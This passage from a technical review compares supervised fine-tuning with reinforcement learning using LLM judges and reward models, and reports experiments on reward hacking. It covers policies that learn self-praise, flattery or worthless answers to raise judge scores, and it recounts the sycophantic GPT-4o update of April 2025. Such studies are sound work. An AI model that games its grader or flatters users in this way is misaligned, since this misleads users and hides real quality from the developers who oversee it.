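Reference answers were also more useful for grading than as training targets. SFT on expert answers scored 20.4%, while RL with a judge that compared responses with a reference answer scored 31.7%. The score depends on many separate points of content, and SFT gives no more weight to an essential warning than to any other phrase of the same length.

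In a related experiment, Gunjal and colleagues graded the responses to every prompt on the same four criteria, which were correctness, completeness, conciseness and helpfulness. The policy trained with these generic criteria did worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics. The team thinks generic criteria miss what each question requires and the mistakes models commonly make on it. A developer who plans to grade only general helpfulness and conciseness should therefore not expect a gain of 15 points.

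The SFT baseline is the weak part of this experiment. Gunjal and colleagues do not describe how they trained it, so more passes through the data or a different learning rate might have improved it. They also don't report how much the HealthBench scores vary between training runs. Two apparently identical settings scored 35.9% and 37.2% in different parts of the paper, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little, though a 15-point difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

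Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different kind of reward. Their reward model consists of a frozen language model, gpt-oss-20b, with added layers that classify a question on three criteria. These layers, not a written assessment, produce the grade. A question gets one point for each criterion it meets:

- Effort means that answering the question takes real thought.
- Evidence means that the question cites particular results or claims in the paper.
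- Grounding means that the question concerns the paper's actual content and would not fit almost any paper. This is a looser requirement than groundedness.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.02 out of 3 before training, 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the human questions and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model to sound like a reviewer without improving its questions. About 42% of the words in the SFT model's questions also appeared on the paper's first page, compared with 27% after reinforcement learning. This fits their conclusion, because a superficial question can be drawn from the abstract alone.

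However, the examples were a poor guide to the three criteria. People who rated human reviewers' questions found that only 54% met the criterion for effort, 46% for evidence and 57% for grounding. SFT on such questions trains a model to imitate the weak ones as well as the strong ones, whereas the reward model was trained to tell them apart. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the choice of examples rather than a limit of SFT. Even after reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model met very few of the criteria.

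### The same answers as examples and as references

Both of those experiments gave reinforcement learning information that SFT lacked, such as a rubric or human ratings. Wang, Wong and Belkin used the same prompts and answers for both methods. Their reward comes from an embedding model rather than a grader that reads and judges the response. The model converts the response and the reference answer into vectors that represent their meaning, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is higher when their directions are closer. A paraphrase of the reference can therefore earn a high reward, while SFT would treat most of its tokens as wrong.

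Three models were trained on 100,000 examples from each of two public datasets, TULU and INFINITY. The rewards came from the larger of two embedding models. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, with an LLM judge again choosing the winners.

| Starting model | Dataset | SFT | Similarity reward | SFT, then similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | TULU | 4.1% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
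| Qwen, 7 billion | TULU | 8.3% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | TULU | 14.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | INFINITY | 14.9% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | INFINITY | 21.0% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | INFINITY | 37.1% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

The similarity reward beat SFT in five of the six cases with this embedding model, but in only four with the smaller one. Wang, Wong and Belkin overstate the improvement by calling it consistent. Without the correction for length, the 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher after SFT on TULU (10.9%) than after training with the similarity reward (10.4%), but the SFT model's answers were about 40% longer.

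Using both methods gave the best result in every row. Llama's results suggest why SFT may need to come first. Before training, Llama won almost no comparisons on AlpacaEval and its answers averaged about 26,500 characters, so reinforcement learning had few good responses to strengthen. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. SFT on INFINITY raised Llama's IFEval score from 18% to 46%, while training with the similarity reward alone left it at about 18%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 42% and reached 57% with the similarity reward, compared with 50% with SFT.

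These results support the usual order, in which SFT teaches the model to produce reasonable answers and reinforcement learning then improves them. Wang, Wong and Belkin mention generative reward models as a possible replacement for the similarity reward but did not test one, so the results do not show how well a generative grader would have worked.

### More SFT instead of reinforcement learning

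A developer who has already used SFT could continue it instead of starting reinforcement learning. NVIDIA tested this option for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. It trained one version with about five passes of SFT, by which point the model had stopped improving, and another with about three passes followed by reinforcement learning. The second version matched or exceeded the first in every area NVIDIA tested.

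This is a demanding baseline, because the SFT data contained more than 18 million samples. Stronger models had written some of the responses, and an LLM judge had filtered part of the data. But the result provides little evidence about grading helpfulness, because the reward came mostly from checks such as unit tests and answer keys. LLM judges graded some tasks, including 12,000 questions about long documents. NVIDIA used its generative reward model in a separate stage and did not compare that stage with additional SFT.

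The experiment also does not show what new SFT data would have achieved. Repeating the same examples stops helping once the model has learned them, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses to learn from.

### Learning from the model's own responses

One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it changes the model less than SFT does. Lambert describes SFT as pulling the policy towards a target text, however unlikely that text is under the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the text, so an update can only adjust the probabilities of outputs the policy already produces.

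An invented example shows how much less reinforcement learning with a grader can change a model than SFT. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in one of three wordings, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, and a wrong answer the other 10% of the time. With a grader that accepts any correct answer, reinforcement learning only has to remove the wrong one. If the three wordings keep their proportions, their probabilities become 56%, 33% and 11%, and the KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11. If all the SFT examples use the wording that the model gave 10% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly is also always correct, but its divergence is ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.3.

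Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether larger shifts make a model forget more of its earlier abilities. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. Because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

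As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly the same. The SFT models also improved on the new task, but their scores on the old benchmarks fell substantially, especially when they learned mathematics. Across both methods, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with the language models. Lambert quotes the higher figure without saying that it comes from the image experiment.

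Shenfeld and colleagues then used the image experiment to check whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The team calculated which correct set of labels was closest to the starting model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The training method therefore seems to matter less than how far the target answers are from the model's existing ones.

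*RLSR* reports the same kind of loss after SFT on public instruction data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 65.4% before training, 57.0% after SFT on TULU and 65.5% after training with the similarity reward. When the similarity reward followed SFT, the score was 57.7%, so reinforcement learning recovered little of the loss. However, the learning rate for SFT was 30 times that for reinforcement learning, which could account for some of the difference.

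A generative grader may not preserve a model's abilities as well as a success-or-failure reward does. Once every sampled answer is correct, a reward of 0 or 1 no longer changes the policy under GRPO. A grader that scores on a scale can still give good answers slightly different scores, so the policy may keep changing. NVIDIA also saw lasting damage from training on one kind of task, which shows that reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting.

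### Learning from bad responses

Another explanation for the lower forgetting, which Shenfeld and colleagues cite from a study by Lai and colleagues, is that the model learns from its failures. To separate the explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that differ in whether they use the model's own samples and whether they lower the probability of bad answers. 1-0 Reinforce learns from the model's own correct answers and gives wrong ones no weight. It reached higher accuracy than methods that learned from other text, with a smaller shift from the starting model. GRPO, which also uses negative weights, did the same. The team concludes that the benefit comes from using the model's own samples, not from the negative weights.

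Even if bad examples don't reduce forgetting, they may still help a model learn the task. For example, the graders that Mahan and colleagues trained showed clear improvement only when their training included failed assessments.

### When grading is easier than writing

Graders may also be easier to train than policies. Writing a good answer about the lamp requires finding the right rule and including only what the customer needs, while checking for an invented exception only requires comparing the answer with the shop's rules. If grading is simpler, a model might learn to do it well from data that would not be enough to teach it to write good answers.

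A learned grader contains no more information about people's preferences than its training data, which a developer could in principle use to train the policy directly. Training a grader first may still help, because the same information can be easier to use in that form. A grader that has learned a simple rule can apply it to thousands of new responses, whereas a policy trained directly would have to work out both the rule and how to satisfy it from finished examples.

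Gunjal and colleagues provide some evidence that a small model can grade well enough when it has a rubric that lists what to look for. In one experiment, they replaced the GPT-4o-mini judge with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about the same size as the policy. With a rubric for each prompt, the policy scored 26.7% after training with the small judge and 27.9% after training with GPT-4o-mini. Without rubrics, the scores were 22.0% and 25.3%. However, GPT-4o had written the rubrics with the help of reference answers, so much of the necessary knowledge came from outside the small judge.

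The advantage of reinforcement learning with a grader over supervised fine-tuning alone probably varies with the criterion. Checking a claim against a short document is usually easier than writing an accurate summary of it, so the advantage is probably larger for accuracy than for conciseness. Judging conciseness requires deciding what the reader needs, which is also one of the harder parts of writing the answer.

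### Better examples for SFT

The case for SFT is strongest when a better model already writes good answers that can serve as training examples, an approach called distillation. SFT can then transfer much of that model's behavior to a smaller model without any grading during training. It can also teach the smaller model answers it would otherwise almost never sample.

The stronger model may have acquired those habits through reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on responses from a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning. The new model performed as well as the copy on the new task and forgot the same amount. Once one model has gone through reinforcement learning, SFT may therefore be enough to pass on the result. NVIDIA used a related approach for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose final version learned from specialised teacher models.

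A developer without a better model can use the grader to choose examples. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, the grader scores them, and SFT uses only the best one. This is often called rejection sampling. Comparing it with ordinary SFT and with reinforcement learning would separate two questions that the experiments above mostly combine:

- If SFT on the selected responses beats SFT on expert answers, the gain comes from the grader and from using the model's own responses, since the training method is the same.
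- If reinforcement learning beats SFT on the selected responses, the gain comes from the rest of the method, including the negative weights and the new responses after each update.

A fair test would give reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the same prompts, the same grader and the same number of graded responses. The developer could also sample new responses from the updated model after each round of SFT and use the grader to select the next training set. If SFT then matched reinforcement learning, training on fresh responses would explain reinforcement learning's advantage better than its negative weights on low-graded responses.

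None of the open-ended comparisons includes a baseline trained with SFT on outputs selected by the grader. Sharma and colleagues showed how much selection can raise the grades. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one question per paper, their reward model gave the questions an average of 0.69 out of 3. When the reward model picked the best of 16 questions, the average was 1.77. They did this to check the reward model and did not train a policy on the selected questions, which would have made a much stronger SFT dataset than human questions that often failed the criteria.

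Selection also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. If SFT reproduces the distribution of the best of n responses exactly, its KL divergence from the starting model is at most

ln n − (n − 1) / n

For 16 responses, this is about 1.8, and for 64 it is still only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer adds a penalty or stops early, so it can find better responses but also has more opportunity to exploit the grader. Ordinary SFT on selected responses is cruder because it discards every response except the selected one. In the lamp example, it treats the padded answer and the inventive one alike. But it is simpler to run, and the developer can read the selected answers before training on them.

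### When the evaluator resembles the grader

Using the same model to grade responses during training and to evaluate the finished policies can bias the comparison towards reinforcement learning. For example, reinforcement learning might raise the grader's score by 10 points, with six from better answers and four from features the grader wrongly rewards, such as a confident tone. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers might raise the score by seven points, all from better answers, because the model wasn't trained against the grader. Reinforcement learning would then score higher even though supervised fine-tuning improved the answers more.

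| Evaluator | Measured gain from reinforcement learning | Measured gain from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader | 10 | 7 |
| A different model that shares half of its errors | 8 | 7 |
| An evaluator that shares none of its errors | 6 | 7 |

SFT is better in this example, but the training grader would score the reinforcement-learning model higher. Evaluating with a different language model reduces this bias only to the extent that the two graders make different mistakes. Models from the same family, or models trained on similar data, may make many of the same mistakes.

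Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as both the training judge and the evaluator, at least in their main experiments. Training and evaluation overlapped only partly, because physicians wrote the test rubrics and language models wrote most of the training rubrics. If training on rubrics similar to the test rubrics had given a large unfair advantage, the policy trained on physicians' rubrics should have benefited most, but it scored slightly lower than the best policy trained on model-written ones. This result does not rule out errors in how GPT-4o-mini applies any rubric, such as giving credit for a vague mention of a symptom.

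They also tested whether judges agree with people. They took about 3,000 clinician-approved answers and used a language model to make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Rubrics helped judges of every size recognise the better answer. But the test covers only the faults the team introduced, and a policy in training may produce others.

Their science experiment provides a more independent check because it tested the policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Policies trained with rubrics beat those trained with an unguided judge by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The smaller gain could mean that some of the HealthBench improvement depends on the judge, but the two tests also measure very different skills. The science experiment did not include an SFT-only policy.

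In *IntelliAsk*, the overlap is complete for the comparison with SFT, since the scores of 0.03 and 0.17 come from the reward model that trained the policy. For a larger policy with 32 billion parameters, the team also carried out a blind human evaluation. Four people rated questions about more than 100 papers:

| Source of the questions | Reward model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after reinforcement learning | 0.55 | 0.66 |
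| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| o3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Human reviewers | – | 1.57 |

People rated all three models slightly higher than the reward model did and ranked them in the same order. This is good evidence against severe exploitation of the reward model, because exploitation should have inflated the trained policy's score from that model relative to the human ratings. However, the policy's lead of 0.06 over Gemini 2.5 Pro is small. In separate comparisons, people also preferred the trained policy's questions to those of the model it started from. The scored human evaluation didn't include an SFT-only model, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning did better than SFT.

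The raters helped write the paper, and they used the same three criteria that had guided the reward model's training. Their ratings test whether the reward model applies those criteria correctly, but not whether the questions are useful. The researchers who wrote the reviewed papers could judge that better.

Human evaluators can also share the grader's errors. If annotators tend to prefer long or confident answers, a grader trained on their choices may learn the same preference, and similar annotators will then reward such answers again in the test. Raters who see one answer at a time can also miss a fault that appears only across many answers, such as an opening line that almost never changes. A better comparison would use people who had no part in training the grader, give them the source documents, hide which method produced each answer, and show them several answers from each policy.

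## How a model learns to exploit its grader

Reinforcement learning makes responses that get high grades more likely, regardless of why they got them. If a grader overrates some feature, such as a confident tone, responses with that feature get higher grades than they deserve, and the policy produces the feature more and more often. Reward hacking usually starts this way, and it requires no intention to deceive.

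### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that an LLM judge gives a response as a sum:

grade = q + b + ε

- q is the true quality of the response.
- b is bias, the points that the judge adds or takes away for features that make the response neither better nor worse.
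- ε is noise, which changes each time the judge grades the response.

A response can reach the top of its group through quality, bias or noise. Suppose these add up to the grade, vary independently and follow normal distributions, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 each for bias and noise. A response graded two points above average then gets, on average, one of those points from quality, half a point from bias and half a point from noise. Each component's expected share is proportional to its variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this rule for a grade made up of quality and independent noise. Because bias depends on the text and noise doesn't, the policy can learn to produce text that the bias favours.

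Under these assumptions, quality still rises with the grade, but more slowly. Average quality can fall only if there is another effect, for example if the features that the grader overrates reduce quality.

The previous section gave the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. It implies that as the penalty weakens and 1/β grows, the policy's averages change at these rates:

rate of change of average quality = Var(q) + Cov(q, b)

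rate of change of average bias = Var(b) + Cov(q, b)

The variance Var measures how much the policy's current responses differ in a property. The covariance Cov is positive if responses with more favourable bias tend to be better, and negative if they tend to be worse. Responses usually differ a lot in quality at first, so average quality rises. Once nearly all are good, differences in grade come mostly from bias. If the overrated responses are worse, the covariance is negative and average quality starts to fall.

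An invented example shows how a model can start to exploit its grader. A weak answer has a true quality of 2, a good one 4, and a flattering one 3. The grader scores the weak and good answers correctly but gives the flattering one an extra 1.5 points, for a grade of 4.5, which is more than the good answer's 4.

| β | Weak | Good | Flattering | Average grade | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
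| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 17% | 80% | 3% | 3.68 | 3.63 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 91% | 6% | 3.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 84% | 16% | 4.08 | 3.84 |
| 0.125 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 4.29 | 3.42 |
| 0.0625 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 4.49 | 3.01 |

The average grade rises in every row, but average quality loses most of its gain after the third row. A developer who watched only the grade would think the model was still improving.

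The bias in this example stays fixed, but in practice it can grow as the policy moves away from the kind of text the grader learned from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that superficial features that once accompanied quality can then dominate the score.

### How far a grader can be trusted

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022 with scalar reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by this model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller grader and scored its responses with both that grader and the large model.

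The small grader's score kept rising while the large one's rose, peaked and fell. The team compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the grader picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the large grader's score R:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − c·d)

PPO: R = d · (a − c·log d)

The constants a and c depend on the grader. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a / (2c). If a better grader halves c and leaves a unchanged, the policy can move twice as far in d before quality falls, and the peak is twice as high. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and the fitted formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

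Gao and colleagues found that larger graders and more grader training data both led to better policies. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the gap between the two graders' scores, whereas NVIDIA saw more exploitation from larger policies while developing Nemotron 3 Ultra. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, both far smaller than Ultra, so their result is weak evidence about current models.

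Generative graders produced the same rise and fall in the creative-writing experiment described earlier, so the pattern is not limited to scalar models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for PPO also fitted those results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of quality.

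Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a grader learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

Training can be modeled as a search for the best response. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of M responses is at most about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the average, which is 3.7 for 1,000 responses and 5.0 for 300,000. Comparisons can identify the best response only among those they cover, so they limit improvement to about this amount. A policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is K can improve by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The two limits are equal when K = ln M, so letting K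 grow well beyond that brings no further gain and gives the policy more room to exploit the grader's errors.

By this rule, ten times as much data justifies increasing the KL limit by only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. They trained scalar graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. They optimised by picking or reweighting sampled responses, so the rule may not apply as closely to GRPO. The rule also doesn't account for a bias that the labellers share, since a grader trained on more of their labels would only learn that bias more accurately.

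### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A KL penalty can keep training from reaching the part of the curve where quality falls. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy, policies trained with a penalty scored higher with the small grader but were not measurably better in true quality. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

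The penalty does not depend on whether a change improves the answer. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers end with a sentence praising the answer, and the grader overrates these answers by 0.5 points. If the answers are otherwise equal, the best policy adds the sentence to 2.7% of them when β is 0.5, to 60% when β is 0.1, and to more than 99.9% when β is 0.04. A real improvement that is worth 0.5 points and also starts in 1% of answers would become just as common at each value of β. A penalty high enough to stop the self-praise would therefore stop the improvement too, so a developer who wants to stop only the self-praise has to change the grader.

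### An experiment with known biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows the judge's exact bias or the true quality of every response. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided both problems by adding a bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one prompted LLM judge scores each response against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, and responses that have it get another 0.5 points. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers record the two scores separately.

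The experiments used four features as biases: particular words, friendly closing phrases, explicit self-praise and a fixed format. Each bias was tested in training on instruction following and on health questions, making eight settings. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

The first judge's score served as the measure of true quality, although that judge must have its own biases. As a check, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 points.

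The team dated the start of hacking to the step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had reached set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 points for the bonus and from 15 to 30% for the share, and used the step that came up most often. An average bonus of 0.10 means that a fifth of all responses have the feature.

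Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, where the total reward kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. The table also gives each model's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instruction following and 42.8 on health.

| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
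|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Friendly closing | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
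| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

All three models that hacked their judges scored lower than the one trained without the bonus. On instruction following, they also scored lower than the untrained model. On health questions, two of the three still did slightly better than the untrained model, so hacking can go unnoticed in a run that brings some real progress.

Scores on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, did not reflect some of the damage. The model that learned self-praise from the instruction data scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's LLM judge gives higher scores for some of the same features.

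### Why some biases take hold sooner

The odds ratio in the table compares how often a feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. If 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, giving an odds ratio of about 0.58.

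Features with higher odds ratios generally took hold sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain that when a feature often accompanies success, training reinforces both, even before the bonus matters much. This fits the covariance term in the earlier formula. When a feature accompanies failure, its bonus must first outweigh the lower task score.

The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the paper suggests, since it rests on six runs and both of the slowest involved self-praise. The team also repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and reports that the relationship held. But in both repeats, the format feature had a higher odds ratio than the word feature and still took hold much later:

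| Bonus | Format, instruction data | Particular words, health data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Odds ratio 0.88, step 316 | Odds ratio 0.79, step 133 |
| 1.0 | Odds ratio 0.95, step 262 | Odds ratio 0.87, step 70 |

The frequency of a feature probably matters as well. If a share p of responses earns a bonus of 0.5, the variance of the bonus is 0.25 · p · (1 − p). This is about 16 times as large for a feature in 20% of responses as for one in 1%, so the common feature spreads much faster at first. The team suspects that hacking did not occur with friendly closings in instruction following or the fixed format in health answers because these features were rare there.

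Once a feature takes hold, it seems to spread faster if the model can produce it easily. In most runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps, but the format bias spread more slowly. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the fixed format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

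Graders can also give high scores to meaningless text. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict before training which of these flaws a policy will exploit. Their LLM judges accepted or rejected the policy's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a reference answer. The team collected 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept.

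A policy can learn to give a worthless answer only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of these that the judge accepts

The policy wrote 256 responses per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of them and passes the judge 30% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A flaw that appears in only 0.5% but passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy should therefore exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

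The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never gave such answers on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 responses containing one of the 14 flaws. The researchers therefore added the flaws to its SFT data. For each flaw, they replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4% of the examples with worthless answers of that kind. They rotated these shares among the flaws to separate how often the policy produced a flaw from how readily the judge accepted it. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, without a KL penalty, in 36 main runs with seven judges.

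The policy exploited a judge in 12 of these runs. Five of the 12 involved one of three held-out judges, which the team had not used to develop the prediction. In six further runs, the team added only two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which flaw the policy exploited first.

| Prediction based on | All 12 exploited main runs | Held-out judges only | Runs with two flaws |
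|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Acceptance by the judge | 6 of 12 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Frequency in the policy's responses | 2 of 12 | – | 4 of 6 |

Exposure also predicted fairly well whether exploitation would happen at all. In the runs with the four other judges, the policy never exploited a flaw that started with fewer than 1.92 rewards per step. For the held-out judges, this threshold was correct in eight of nine runs.

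A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show whether a policy can exploit it. In one comparison, a verifier trained to check answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was trained from. Yet on hard problems, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one. Training had made the verifier better at judging ordinary answers but also more likely to accept some worthless ones.

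The GRPO formula helps explain why all the exploitation happened on hard problems. On easy problems, most responses in a group earn the reward for being correct, so an accepted worthless answer scores barely above the group average. On hard problems, it may be the only response that earns a reward. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses to hard problems and about two thirds of those to easy ones, so the advantage of each accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

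Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted more readily. Once most responses in a group share the same flaw, only a response that the judge is more likely to accept still has an advantage.

The study is a strong test of a narrow case. It used a single small policy, problems with whole-number answers and flaws that other researchers had already catalogued. Without the added examples, the policy did not exploit any flaw within 300 steps. The judges answered yes or no, and the flawed responses contained no real attempt at an answer. A helpfulness grader, by contrast, gives partial credit, and a feature such as flattery can appear in an otherwise good response. Multiplying frequency by reward should still apply, but nobody has shown that it predicts as well for such graders.

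### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI described the causes a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

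According to this account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

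A weighted sum shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 4 points and a flattering one 3, while user ratings give them 3 and 5. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins 3.8 to 3.4. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins 3.8 to 3.6. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said what kind of grader turned the ratings into a reward, so the case is evidence about user ratings, not about generative reward models in particular.

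The checks before release failed for related reasons. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but such trials are measured partly by thumbs-up ratings, so they shared some of the new reward signal's bias. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

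### Rubrics that separate excellent from good responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a grader's mistakes matter most among the best responses. The optimal policy under a KL penalty concentrates on whatever the grader scores highest. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses receives 63% of the policy's probability. A grader that confuses poor responses with very poor ones does little harm by comparison, because the policy soon stops producing either.

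Excellent responses are hard to get from the policy, so the team took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then compared two of the best responses and added what distinguished them to the rubric. On a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, for example, two strong answers had the same score until GPT-4.1 added the criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging.

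Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers against the rubrics. They compared the results with SFT on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, which had already been fine-tuned.

| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
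| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| SFT | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| GRPO with the first rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| GRPO, refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, refined with one pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, refined with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Whether reinforcement learning was worthwhile depended on the quality of the rubrics. With the first rubrics, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general prompts and health questions, but with the most refined rubrics it did better than SFT in all three areas.

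Refinement also postponed overoptimisation. Policies trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined only once, peaked early and then declined rapidly. With the most refined rubrics, the decline came much later. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of pairs of strong responses before refinement and 47.9% after it. Ties count as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing, but it does show that even the refined rubrics missed most of the distinctions that matter for the theory.

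GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers chose this to remove disagreement between the rubric writer and the final judge, but it means the win rates measure success by GPT-4.1's standards. HealthBench provides a more independent check because its criteria come from physicians. The HealthBench score was 0.300 with the first rubrics and 0.351 with the most refined ones. Longer rubrics also carry a risk, since the medical experiment described earlier showed that a policy can satisfy easy criteria while its main advice gets worse.

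### Auditing a judge before training

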